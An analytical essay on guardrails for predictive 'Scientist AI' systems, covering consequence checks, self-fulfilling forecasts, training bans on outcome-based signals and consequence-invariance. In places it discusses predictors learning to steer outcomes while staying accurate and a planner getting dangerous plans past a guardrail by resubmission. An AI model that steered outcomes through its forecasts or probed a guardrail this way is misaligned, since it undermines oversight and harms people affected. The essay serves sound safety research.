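Many guardrails check what a text says without estimating its consequences. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), for example, analyses a "guardian" model that labels text as harmful or not. The paper's formal model treats harmful texts as a fixed subset of all possible texts, and measures the guardian by the share of that subset it labels harmful.

A content check of this kind is simpler to build and test because people can label examples in advance, without waiting to see what readers do. It also avoids the apparent contradiction in the Scientist AI design, since it does not predict how an answer will influence anyone.

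But the harm from an answer often depends on circumstances outside the text. "The bank has a 10 percent chance of failing" contains no dangerous instructions, so a content check could easily pass it. The answer about the dam becomes harmless once engineers repair the gate, although its wording stays the same. A consequence check can take such circumstances into account if its forecasts are good.

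Designers could write a content rule against publishing any forecast about a bank. They would then be predicting the effects themselves, with a single prediction for all such forecasts. The rule would also block forecasts that reassure depositors or help a regulator act in time.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Without such an algorithm, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not show how often errors occur in practice, and guards can enforce some policies exactly.

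Code can exactly enforce the policy "block every answer that the predictor scores at α or above", as long as the predictor always returns a score. The guardrail can still make mistakes, because the score may be wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes both risk classifiers and predictive models as approximations to a safe set that nobody knows exactly. A cautious approximation excludes some safe outputs, while an optimistic one lets some unsafe outputs through.

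### What counts as harm

Either kind of check requires someone to define harm. In the 2026 design, people choose H and can describe it in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues call this choice very difficult, and say that a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail, and the predictor is not trained to cause or prevent H.

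The data may not distinguish harm from a record of harm. If every past act of sabotage appears in a police database, then the theories "sabotage occurred" and "the database shows sabotage" fit the evidence equally well. Their predictions differ only if somebody tampers with the database. The 2024 paper suggests that the plausible set could help here, because with a small enough k it probably contains both theories until the first tampering occurs. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail could block an action that would cause tampering.

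Definitions of harm can also give different results for the same facts. Suppose 10 out of 100 patients will die if a system gives no medical advice. If it gives advice, those ten will live, but ten others will die. The advice leaves the probability of death at 0.10, so the excess log-odds are zero. Under a causal definition based only on this probability, the advice does no harm. Under a counterfactual definition, which compares what happens to each patient with what would have happened to that patient without it, the advice harms ten people.

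The 2024 paper requires only that harm be an event that either happens or doesn't, and does not choose between specific accounts of harm. Designers could define H as "somebody dies who would have lived without the advice", but the predictor would then need to know more than the death rates with and without advice. Designers also cannot find out which definition a system uses just by watching it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observers cannot infer from an AI agent's behaviour alone how harmful it considers its own decisions.

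## Do the two requirements contradict each other?

A guardrail needs to know what people will do with an answer, whereas designers want the answer itself to leave that effect out. Whether the two requirements clash depends on what it means to treat an answer as causally inert. It could mean any of the following:

- **A belief.** The system's model of the world contains no causal path from its answers to anything else.
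- **A supposition.** The model does contain such paths, but one particular question asks what would happen if nobody read the answer.
- **A training restriction.** Training never rewards the system for what its answers bring about, whatever the model contains about their effects.

Only the belief is incompatible with a guardrail.

### Believed inertness disables the guardrail

Suppose the forecaster's model of the bank has no path from her forecast to the depositors. In that model, the probability of failure stays at 0.10 whatever she announces, even if she announces that the bank is certain to fail. In general, for every answer q,

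Q(H | c, do(release q)) = Q(H | c, do(abstain))

The excess log-odds of harm are therefore zero for every answer, so no threshold α can separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The guardrail withholds any answer whose excess is at least α, which means it withholds every answer if α is zero and none if α is positive.

This can go wrong even if the system isn't certain that its answers are inert. Suppose it gives weight 0.7 to the theory that nobody reacts to its forecasts, and 0.3 to the true bank formula. (These numbers, like all the others for the bank, are illustrative.) It then estimates the probability of failure after announcing 0.50 as 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22. The excess log-odds are about 0.93, so a guardrail with an α of 1 releases a forecast that multiplies the risk of failure by five. If the weight on the inert theory were 0.6, the excess would be about 1.15 and the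 guardrail would block the forecast.

The belief could also make the evidence that a system is safe unreliable. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with abstaining on every question. They measure this rise with the ideal posterior. If the posterior rules out any influence of answers on H, the calculated rise is zero and no predictor counts as dangerous. This is correct if answers cannot influence H, but if they do, even a predictor that causes bank runs is classed as safe.

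The 2026 design does treat answers as causally inert, but only with respect to the past. It allows only causal models in which the predictor's released answers did not cause any record in its own training data. This assumption is true because the answers come after the data, and it doesn't affect the guardrail because H is in the future.

The predictor's data contain no examples of what its answers do, so it would have to learn their effects from other evidence. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. For example, depositors who read an AI forecast next month should react by the same mechanism as depositors who read newspaper rumours decades ago, so records of old bank runs are informative. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the data.

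### Two questions for one model

A supposition applies to one question and leaves the model unchanged. An engineer can calculate how far an empty bridge sags, and then how far it sags under a 40-tonne lorry. Doing the first calculation doesn't mean she thinks lorries weigh nothing.

In the forecaster's model, one path to failure runs from the bank's books and another runs from the announcement through the depositors. She can put two questions to this model:

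1. What happens if she releases nothing? She sets the announcement to "no forecast", leaves the books alone and works forward. The probability of failure is 0.10.
2. What happens if she releases q? She sets the announcement to q, again leaves the books alone and works forward. The probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.9q.

These are two interventions on the same variable in the same model. They would contradict each other only if they gave different probabilities for the same announcement. The result for "no forecast" is both the self-excluding answer and the baseline that the guardrail needs.

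*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* expresses both questions as a single function. The function takes any report the oracle might give, including an empty one for a refusal, and returns the probability of the event if the oracle gives that report. In the paper's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. The probability is 0.40 if the oracle refuses to answer, but it falls to about 0.31 if the oracle announces 0.40, because the founder and her investors react to the forecast.

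Both questions have to be about interventions. Suppose a guardrail has run for years and has mostly stayed silent about fragile banks. Silence is then evidence of fragility, and a predictor that conditioned on it might put the probability of failure at 0.30 instead of 0.10. From that baseline, the excess for a forecast of 0.50 is only about 0.85, and a guardrail with an α of 1 would release the forecast. Heitzig notes that conditioning and intervening give different results only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. The records of a long-running guardrail would give it plenty of data on that process.

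The supposition must also apply only to the question it belongs to. If a user's question contains "assuming that nobody reads the answer" and the scaffold copies this into c, the context for the harm check, both harm estimates may describe a world without readers. The excess would then be zero and the guardrail would pass every answer, as if the system treated its answers as inert. Designers can avoid this by expressing the supposition as an intervention, do(abstain), which the scaffold sets separately for each question.

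### The bank with a threshold of 1

An α of 1 means that the guardrail blocks any forecast that multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.72 or more.

| Announced forecast | Probability of failure | Excess log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.75 | Release |
| 0.10 (the unread answer) | 0.14 | 0.38 | Release |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.99 | Release |
| 0.50 (the self-consistent answer) | 0.50 | 2.20 | Refuse |
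| 1 | 0.95 | 5.14 | Refuse |

The guardrail releases 0.10, which is too low once people have read it, and refuses 0.50, the only forecast that would still be right. It does this because it measures harm and doesn't check accuracy. It would even release a forecast of 0, which is false but reassuring, because the predictor is the component that is supposed to prevent false forecasts.

The literature on performativity gives a reason to welcome the refusal of 0.50. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin study predictions that officials use to decide who gets a scarce good, such as a hospital bed. They imagine onlookers who bet on which pneumonia patients will die, and doctors who learn of the bets. If the onlookers bet that patients with asthma are at low risk, the doctors send those patients home, and many do badly. If they bet on a high risk, the doctors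 treat the patients intensively and most survive. The onlookers can win only by announcing a moderate risk and hoping for moderate care, which leaves the patients worse off than they needed to be.

Zezulka and Genin object that anyone who judges predictions only by whether they come true cannot recognise a self-fulfilling prophecy as a problem. A guardrail adds a test other than accuracy, so it can block a forecast that would be perfectly accurate.

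The 2026 paper doesn't make clear which of the two forecasts the guardrail would apply to. In Bengio and colleagues' definition of the excess log-odds, q is an approximately self-consistent answer chosen by the scaffold, which is 0.50 for the bank. But their rule for withholding answers sets q to the predictor's ordinary answer, Q(y | x), which is 0.10 if the user asked the self-excluding question. With an α of 1, the system would withhold the answer under one definition and publish it under the other.

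### Removing the incentive and keeping the knowledge

The training restriction also leaves the guardrail intact, because it limits the reasons for which training may prefer one predictor to another, not what a predictor may know. As Bengio and colleagues state it, training must contain no signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers.

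Suppose training produces two versions of the predictor. Version A estimates that announcing 0.50 would raise the bank's probability of failure to 0.50, and version B estimates that it would leave the probability at 0.10. The developers may keep A because its estimates are closer to the posterior, but not because they expect fewer banks to fail if they deploy it. Both reasons favour A here, but repeatedly selecting for the second reason would favour predictors that push events in the preferred direction, whether or not their answers were accurate.

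Developers could break this rule without noticing. If users complained about refusals, a developer might choose whichever version got the most answers past the guardrail. The guardrail's verdicts are predictions about consequences, so this choice would rank the versions by the predicted consequences of deploying them. It would also favour version B, which predicts no danger from announcing 0.50.

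The guardrail chooses based on consequences. Bengio and colleagues see no conflict in this, because the choice happens in the scaffold, under an explicit rule that people can audit, and the result never goes back into the predictor's training as a reward.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar separation in their diagram of the counterfactual oracle, where people's reactions to the answer never affect the reward. Their diagrams describe an agent that knows the structure it is in, so the oracle can know that people react to its answers and still gain no reward from exploiting those reactions.

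An ordinary supervised system also behaves as if its answers had no effect, but we can't tell from this behavior whether it lacks knowledge of its influence or has that knowledge and doesn't use it. A harm query can help distinguish the two cases. If we ask what happens to the bank when someone releases 0.50, a system with that knowledge should answer 0.50, and a system that assumes it has no influence will answer 0.10.

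### Two numbers for two worlds

The two requirements do not contradict each other, but the answer of 0.10 still applies to a hypothetical month in which nobody reads a forecast. The guardrail's estimate for the depositors' actual month is 0.14.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its outputs depend only on its prior, its data and the class of models it considers, and not on any preference about what effects the outputs have. Both numbers can be honest in this sense, but the system already had the number that was better for depositors when it released the worse one.

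Publishing both numbers seems the obvious remedy, and Zezulka and Genin recommend something similar for hospitals. In the data behind their pneumonia example, patients with asthma rarely died, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. An algorithm trained on these data rates such patients as low risk, and a doctor may take that as a reason to send them home. Zezulka and Genin trace the mistake to what the algorithm estimates:

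Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

D is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 if not. Y¹ is her outcome with the treatment and Y⁰ is her outcome without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. A standard forecast estimates Y, the outcome she actually has, so it mixes her prospects with a guess about whether the doctors will treat her. The proposal is to estimate Y⁰ and Y¹ separately and report both.

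The two questions about the bank have the same form, with the release of a forecast as the treatment. For a forecast of 0.10, the probability of failure is 0.10 without release and 0.14 with it. If the guardrail released such forecasts half the time, a standard forecast would be 0.12, which is wrong whether or not the forecast is released. This supports keeping the two questions separate.

Zezulka and Genin assume that reporting the two outcomes affects which treatment people choose but not the outcome of each treatment. They describe two ways this assumption could fail. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital may become complacent and treat her less carefully. A patient who overhears the prediction may be so alarmed that she responds less well to treatment. They consider both unlikely if the people who choose the treatment don't carry it out, and if the predictions are either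 kept private or shared with appropriate sensitivity.

These conditions hold inside the guardrail. The two estimates go to the scaffold, code that only chooses between releasing and abstaining. As long as nobody leaks them, no depositor can react to them, so the estimates stay valid while the scaffold compares them.

The assumption fails if the system publishes both numbers, because the release is the treatment here, and changing its text changes the treatment. The predictor calculated 0.14 for an announcement of "0.10", and a notice that says "0.10 without this notice, 0.14 with it" could have a different effect. If depositors react to the larger number, the notice is out of date as soon as they read it, and repeated corrections would climb towards 0.50. A guardrail with an α of 1 would stop the corrections once the larger number passed 0.20.

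Even the 0.10 needs a label to show that it describes a month without a forecast. People read the label along with the number, so the guardrail needs to estimate the effect of both together.

Zezulka and Genin also warn against choosing predictions for their effects. In an invented example, officials in Graz reserve training places for unemployed people at moderate risk of staying out of work. The modellers label more women as moderate risk to help them get places. This works until the officials notice that the risk estimates have shifted and start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

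A guardrail interferes less than this, because it never changes a forecast. But with an α of 1, the public would see forecasts for this bank only up to about 0.20. Depositors who worked out the rule would take silence as bad news, so withholding a forecast would also carry a risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that the threshold needs separate analysis where it isn't.

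### Should the system know about its influence at all?

Some designers might want self-exclusion to keep the system ignorant of its influence as well as unrewarded for it. If training accidentally gave the system a goal, it would find it hard to pursue that goal through its readers without knowing that it could influence them. Ignorance would be a second safeguard in case the training restriction failed.

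Harm queries remove that defence, because the predictor must contain something equivalent to 0.05 + 0.9q to estimate the harm from every possible forecast. The guardrail uses this relationship to find the forecasts it should block, but a system optimising for the bank's failure could use it to find the forecast most likely to cause that failure.

The 2026 design requires this knowledge. Bengio and colleagues specify that training must give at least a minimum weight to harm queries, including every query whose released answer could change the probability of the harm event H. The predictor therefore trains on its own influence wherever that influence could affect H. This fits the project's guiding principle, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as separating understanding, however deep or broad, from "preference over how the world unfolds".

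Giving up on keeping the system ignorant of its answers' effects seems reasonable, because that ignorance would be hard to maintain in a capable system. A model that can explain past bank runs has already learned that depositors react to published forecasts, and it would only need to infer that its own answers are published forecasts too. To prevent this, designers would have to build in the false belief that the system's own answers are an exception, which is the same belief that disables the guardrail.

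The drawback is that safety depends more heavily on the training restriction. If the restriction fails and the predictor acquires a goal, it already contains information about how its answers affect people. A designer who still wanted the answering system to lack that information would have to train a separate model for the harm queries. The 2025 proposal's second instance of the same Scientist AI wouldn't be enough, because two copies of one trained model contain the same information.

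## How does the Scientist AI design separate predicting from refusing?

Earlier research on oracles mostly tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues instead propose training the system while it is contained, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the outcomes of its predictions. A guardrail cannot be disinterested, because its purpose is to prevent a particular outcome. Their 2026 design therefore keeps the guardrail's decisions out of the predictor's training.

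### What the model computes and what readers see

The design keeps apart three things that an ordinary forecasting system would treat as one:

- The trained predictor, Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). It always returns a number.
- The released answer is whatever reaches readers, which is either a number or "no prediction".
- The guarded policy is the rule by which the scaffold releases an answer or abstains.

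For the bank, the predictor might return 0.50 while the newspapers print nothing, because the guarded policy withheld the forecast.

The predictor's causal models also include the released answer as a variable, along with the bank's books and the depositors. The predictor can therefore estimate what would follow from an announcement that nobody has made. But including the answer makes the definitions circular, because "The system announced 0.50" is itself a statement about the world. A user can ask how probable it is, and the reply is another released answer that somebody else can ask about. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by building the set of statements in levels, each of which adds the released answers to questions about the level below.

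A second trained model, the Explainer, helps with hard questions. If a user asks about the bank, it might suggest that "the bank holds bad loans" and "a rival is spreading rumours" are relevant. The predictor estimates the probability of each and uses them in its answer. Only the predictor has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer a generator, say that it can be allowed to produce misleading or self-serving arguments sometimes, because the predictor evaluates whatever it proposes.

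### Keeping the effects of answers out of training

Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer do() questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail given do(0.10). They also require that no training signal reach the predictor through the released answer.

The bank shows what this rule about training signals prevents. (The numbers are again an illustration.) Suppose training simulates an announcement of 0.10, after which the bank fails with probability 0.14, and penalises the squared error of the forecast. Neural networks usually learn by small adjustments. Training works out how the penalty would change if the output rose slightly, then moves the output in the direction that lowers the penalty. Raising the output from 0.10 has two effects:

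- The estimate gets closer to 0.14, which lowers the penalty at a rate of 0.08.
- The announcement gets more alarming and the bank's fate becomes harder to predict, which raises the penalty at a rate of 0.72.

If training counts both effects, it pushes the output down towards 0, where the public is calm and the outcome is easy to predict, so the predictor learns to steer the outcome. If training counts only the first effect and keeps the announcement at 0.10, the output rises to 0.14, the right answer to the question about do(0.10).

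The wider ban on consequence-dependent signals covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice between checkpoints (versions of the network saved during training). Developers may compare checkpoints on the fixed data, but not on how the checkpoints' forecasts turned out after release. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the ban rules out standard reinforcement learning and objectives that optimise anticipated future performance.

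Bengio and colleagues suggest that one way to comply is to split the objective into a part that scores the predictor's explanations of the data and a part that scores its forecasts. Errors in the forecasts must not change the explanations. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty on questions about next month by altering the predictor's account of last month's books. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this split satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

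The paper also leaves its formal treatment of announcements unfinished. It acknowledges that terms such as do(0.50) are not part of the language in which it defines queries. It sketches a standard repair, which treats an intervention as conditioning on an extra variable, and leaves the details to later work. Closing this gap is important because the guardrail depends entirely on queries that use such terms.

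A predictor might also acquire goals without being rewarded for having them. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. The reason it gives is that such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. A commenter objected that the post's examples start with an advanced agent trapped in a box, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from them.

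Bengio and colleagues' objective also penalizes a predictor that changes an answer because of the answer's effects, since only the exact posterior has zero loss and the change makes the predictor less accurate. An imperfect predictor's errors could still form a harmful pattern, and a separate theorem addresses how rare such predictors are. Fornasiere and colleagues also want to start from random weights, because a random network is very unlikely to make the many coordinated choices that a persistent goal requires.

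### Shuffling the future

In addition to a rule about code that bans certain training signals, Bengio and colleagues want a mathematical property that captures having no preference about outcomes. They use symmetry, meaning that a predictor with no preference between two equally probable futures should treat them alike.

Suppose a regulator will toss a fair coin next month to decide which of two identical banks, East or West, she inspects. We can relabel every possible future so that heads becomes tails and East becomes West. This leaves the past and all the prior probabilities as they were. The paper calls such a relabelling a consequence shuffle, written σ. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

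Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The predictor must therefore give "East survives, given that she inspects East" the same probability as "West survives, given that she inspects West". Adjusting its estimates to protect East would break the rule.

The Bayesian posterior always obeys it. If P is the prior and D is the data, then

P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy and σx and D) / P(σx and D) = P(y and x and D) / P(x and D) = P(y | x, D)

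The middle step works because a shuffle changes neither the data nor any prior probability.

An objective that rewards the consequences of forecasts is not invariant under the shuffle. Suppose it gives predictor A a smaller penalty than an equally accurate predictor B, only because A's forecasts help East survive and B's help West. After the shuffle, B's forecasts help East, so B would get the smaller penalty. An invariant objective gives each predictor the same penalty before and after the shuffle, so it can't penalize A less for that reason.

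A predictor can be perfectly invariant without being accurate, for example by answering 0.5 to everything. A half-trained network, however, will almost certainly make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every predictor it passes through. Each update must treat a predictor and its shuffled version symmetrically. They concede that this is hard to test from the outside, and that the exact relationship between the symmetry and the plain ban on consequence-dependent signals needs more study.

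### A random walk that forecasts can push

The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along the whole numbers. The system forecasts each step, and the forecast influences the step. If it announces a probability of 0.7 for "right", the marker goes right with probability 0.7. A forecast below 1/4 has the same effect as 1/4, and one above 3/4 has the same effect as 3/4.

Any forecast between those limits comes true, so accuracy alone can't rule out steering. A predictor could announce 0.75 whenever the marker is left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it is right of 5. Starting from 0, the marker would reach 5 after ten steps on average, and every forecast along the way would be correct.

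Symmetry does rule this out. One shuffle reflects the line around 0, swapping left with right and turning each released forecast q into 1 − q. If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast of "right" at position z exceeds 0.5, an invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

Steering towards 5 requires a push to the right at both 3 and −3, so b would have to be 0.25 at both. But under the rule, if b(3) is 0.25, b(−3) must be −0.25, so the predictor must pull towards −5 on one side as strongly as it pulls towards 5 on the other.

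Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. A predictor can still steer the marker towards 0, because pushing left from 3 and right from −3 satisfies the equation. It can also steer towards any other outcome that stays the same when left and right are swapped. For example, an invariant predictor could push the marker away from 0 on both sides, which would be bad if the harm event were "the marker ends up more than 100 steps from where it started".

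The strength of the protection also depends on how many shuffles exchange the event with another event that the predictor's queries can express. The paper calls this a critical caveat but does not analyse it. In the bank example, failure has a probability of 0.10 and survival 0.90, so no shuffle can swap the two. Suppose the bank fails if a draw from ten equally likely numbers gives 1, and survives otherwise. A shuffle can swap 1 with 2, which exchanges failure with one particular way of surviving. This constrains a predictor biased towards failure only if its queries can distinguish "the bank survives because the number was 2" from other kinds of survival.

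The example also assumes a prior under which all released forecasts are equally likely. If the prior were instead certain that the system would issue one particular set of self-fulfilling forecasts, those forecasts would be the posterior, and the posterior is always invariant. A prior certain of forecasts that steer the marker to 5 would therefore make the steering predictor count as disinterested. Bengio and colleagues accept that any definition the posterior satisfies will be sensitive to the prior in this way.

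A second version avoids this dependence. The marker moves around a circle, starting from a point set by a random draw after deployment. Shuffling only that draw rotates the circle, so an invariant predictor has to treat every position alike. It could push the marker clockwise everywhere, but not towards any chosen point.

### Putting the preference in the scaffold

The guarded policy is designed to break the predictor's symmetry between left and right. Suppose H is the marker reaching 5 on its next step, and the marker takes a fair step if no forecast is released. At position 4, releasing a forecast of 0.75 raises the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.75, an excess of about 1.10 in log-odds. With an α of 1, the scaffold abstains. At −4, the mirror-image forecast of 0.25 has no effect on H, so the scaffold releases it.

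Bengio and colleagues accept this asymmetry because it is in the scaffold, where it is governed by rules that people can audit. Those rules must cover every choice made outside the predictor, including which of several candidate answers to release. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig writes that this division closely matches how he would implement his own proposal. He notes that the scaffold then has to choose between several self-consistent answers, since the predictor needs only a unique posterior.

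An auditor can check a line of code that compares the estimated harm with the threshold α more easily than she can find a preference hidden in a neural network's weights. But she can't tell from the code whether the estimate is right. That depends on the predictor, so developers have to include harm in its training.

The training objective is an average of the losses on individual queries, so it penalizes errors on harm queries only if those queries have weight in the average. Suppose the predictor estimates that announcing 0.50 leaves the bank's probability of failure at 0.10, when the posterior probability is 0.50. With a squared-error loss, the loss on that query is 0.16. If harm queries make up 1 percent of training and the predictor is this wrong on all of them, the errors add 0.0016 to the average loss. If training included no harm queries, these errors would add nothing.

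Training on these queries doesn't teach the predictor to prevent harm, because the penalty depends on the estimate's distance from the posterior and not on whether the estimate makes a release more or less likely. An estimate of 0.90 would also receive a penalty of 0.16, since it is just as far from the posterior of 0.50.

The training questions still have to respect the symmetry, so a question about one future must get the same weight as the corresponding question about any future that a shuffle exchanges with it. Developers therefore can't train only on questions about the catastrophe they fear. In the bank example with ten numbers, questions about the bank failing would need matching questions about it surviving because the number was 2. Covering harm thoroughly could therefore take many more questions.

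### A third number for the bank

The scaffold also has to query the right probability. The plain posterior, Q(y | x), doesn't specify what the system will release, so it averages over the possibilities and doesn't exclude the influence of the system's own answer.

As an illustration, suppose the predictor gives an 80 percent chance that the system will abstain on the bank question and a 20 percent chance that it will announce 0.50. Suppose also that neither would be evidence about the bank's books. The plain posterior is then

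0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18

Spreading the 20 percent evenly over all forecasts from 0 to 1 would give the same result, because their average is 0.50. Either way, 0.18 is not the probability of failure in a month without a forecast. The scaffold has to include do(abstain) in the query to get that probability.

| Query | Answer | Probability of failure if released | Excess log-odds | Verdict with α = 1 |
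|---|---|---|---|---|
| With do(abstain) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.38 | Release |
| Plain posterior | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.88 | Release |
| Self-consistent answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.20 | Refuse |

The 2026 paper's rule for withholding answers points to the middle row, but its definition of the excess log-odds points to the last row, so whether the forecast passes depends on which one the scaffold follows. In the worst case, the scaffold would test 0.18 and then release 0.50. The forecast would pass with a score of 0.88 and multiply the bank's risk of failure by five. The guardrail has to test the number that readers will see, whichever answer the designers prefer.

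The plain posterior is a poor choice for another reason, which is that it depends on guesses about the guardrail. Suppose the predictor gives probability r to the release of the plain posterior itself, and otherwise expects the system to abstain. The answer must then satisfy

Q = (1 − r) × 0.10 + r × (0.05 + 0.9Q)

If r is 0.2, the answer is about 0.11, and the guardrail releases it. If r is 0.8, the answer is about 0.21, with an excess of 1.06, and the guardrail refuses it. In both cases, the predictor puts most of its probability on the wrong outcome, even though it has the right formula for the bank.

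### Learning from earlier answers

The ban on feedback applies to a single training run with a fixed set of data. Developers will presumably train new versions on newer data, which will include events that earlier answers influenced. Bengio and colleagues allow this if developers record those events as ordinary observations. One might object that a series of runs could form a feedback loop even though no single run contains one.

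They reply that the current run gains nothing from changing what future runs will learn. Suppose the system announces a forecast of 0.50 in March and depositors panic. A predictor trained in June can learn from this how strongly depositors react, but neither predictor is rewarded for causing a panic. The new data should also improve the guardrail by giving it direct evidence of the effects of releasing a forecast.

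I think this reply works if developers are careful about two things. First, they need to record the system's announcements along with the events that followed. Suppose the system announced 0.50 for many similar banks and half of them failed, but the records mention only the failures. The next predictor might estimate that such banks fail half the time without any forecast. It would then estimate the same risk whether the system announced 0.50 or abstained, so the excess would be zero and the guardrail would release the forecast.

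Developers also have to avoid choosing between designs by how accurate their forecasts turned out to be. Suppose a company tries two systems for a year and keeps the one with the smaller squared error. In the bank example, it would keep a system that always announces 0 over one that always announces 0.10, because reassuring depositors makes the outcome easier to predict. The company has then selected for steering, even though neither system's training used a forbidden signal. The paper forbids choosing checkpoints by errors measured after deployment, and the same rule needs to cover decisions about what to build next.

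Someone could also deliberately choose the data or the prior so that an honest posterior leads to harmful outcomes. Bengio and colleagues leave this possibility outside the scope of their argument.

### Is the whole system an agent?

Another objection is that a predictor connected to a veto is just an agent in two parts. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They call a system goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Even a classifier that gives one class double weight has a preference in this sense. The guarded system is also goal-directed by this standard, because it treats H differently from other outcomes, as the marker example showed.

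The scaffold is still a very limited agent if it can only release an answer or abstain. A system trying to save the bank as best it could would announce a 0 probability of failure, which lowers the actual probability to 0.05, rather than stay silent, which leaves it at 0.10. A veto can't do this because it doesn't choose the forecast. It blocks answers whose estimated harm is above a threshold and treats the rest alike. With more options, the scaffold would be more like an ordinary agent.

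Bengio and colleagues agree that the overall system may be an agent even when the predictor isn't, for example if the scaffold consults an untrusted agent and uses the predictor to check the agent's proposals. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe one such system, in which a scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Explicit criteria then determine whether the action goes ahead, needs human approval or is replaced by a safer fallback.

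The scaffold may also search databases and run other tools, which answers the worry that a passive predictor couldn't compete with systems that gather their own information. The predictor may receive the results only as context for a query, because training it on feedback from its own interactions with the world would bring back the pressure to steer outcomes, which the design is meant to exclude.

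This arrangement keeps the goal visible, but it requires more accurate estimates from the predictor, because a planner can keep submitting new proposals, whereas a person asking about the bank usually accepts a refusal. If the guardrail wrongly passed one dangerous plan in a thousand, and its errors were independent, a planner that submitted a thousand different dangerous plans would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

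Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in an interview that he believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 paper doesn't establish this, because its argument covers only misalignment that arises from the predictor itself and leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

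## Which answer should be released when the answer changes the outcome?

A guardrail can block a forecast, but something else has to decide which forecast to put in front of it. One natural requirement is that a forecast should still be right after people have read it. Bengio and colleagues write this condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(q))

Here y is the event, x is the background to the question, and do(q) sets the released answer to q. The forecast must equal the probability the predictor gives the event once the public has heard that forecast. A value of q that satisfies this condition is a self-consistent answer. Bengio and colleagues consider such answers the most coherent with the predictor's model of the world, but note that the equation can have several solutions or none.

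### One solution, several or none

The bank has one solution, 0.50, because its condition is q = 0.05 + 0.9q.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example in which no prediction can be correct. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient dies 90 percent of the time without extra care and 20 percent of the time with it. If the system predicts 90 percent, the patient gets the care and her risk falls to 20 percent. If it predicts 20 percent, she doesn't get the care and her risk is 90 percent. Every other prediction is wrong too, because the hospital's reaction jumps at 70 percent. If the risk changed smoothly with the prediction, at least one prediction would always be correct.

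When no forecast satisfies the condition, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release one that comes close. In the hospital example, the closest is exactly 70 percent. That is just too low to trigger the extra care, so 90 percent of these patients die and the forecast misses by 20 percentage points. A forecast of 71 percent would save most of the patients, but it would miss by 51 points because only 20 percent would die. The guardrail wouldn't block the 70 percent forecast if patients would also get no extra care without a forecast, since releasing it would then add no risk.

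Heitzig's startup example has three solutions. If p is the announced probability of success, the actual probability is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts matches the actual probability once announced. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable, however. If the oracle announces slightly less than 0.8, the actual probability is lower still, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 0.1. If it announces slightly more, they bring the forecast up to 0.9.

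### A choice among futures

Accuracy can't settle whether to tell the founder 0.1 or 0.9. Either forecast would be correct once announced, and both have an average squared error of 0.09. But her company will probably fail if the oracle announces 0.1 and probably succeed if it announces 0.9, so whoever picks the forecast largely decides whether the company succeeds.

Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, using the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast causes the price change it predicts. We might want the oracle to pick whichever forecast is better for humanity, but then it would need to know what is better for humanity, which is the alignment question that oracles were supposed to avoid.

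They would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its forecast when choosing it, but they say nobody yet knows how to reliably train one. They also discuss having the oracle predict what would happen if people instead read the output of a much simpler, fixed oracle. If the simple oracle always gave 0.10 for the bank, the main oracle would answer 0.14. This method gives a single number without searching for a self-consistent one. But designers have to choose the simple oracle, and the main oracle's answer is still wrong once released.

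### Choosing by lower predicted harm

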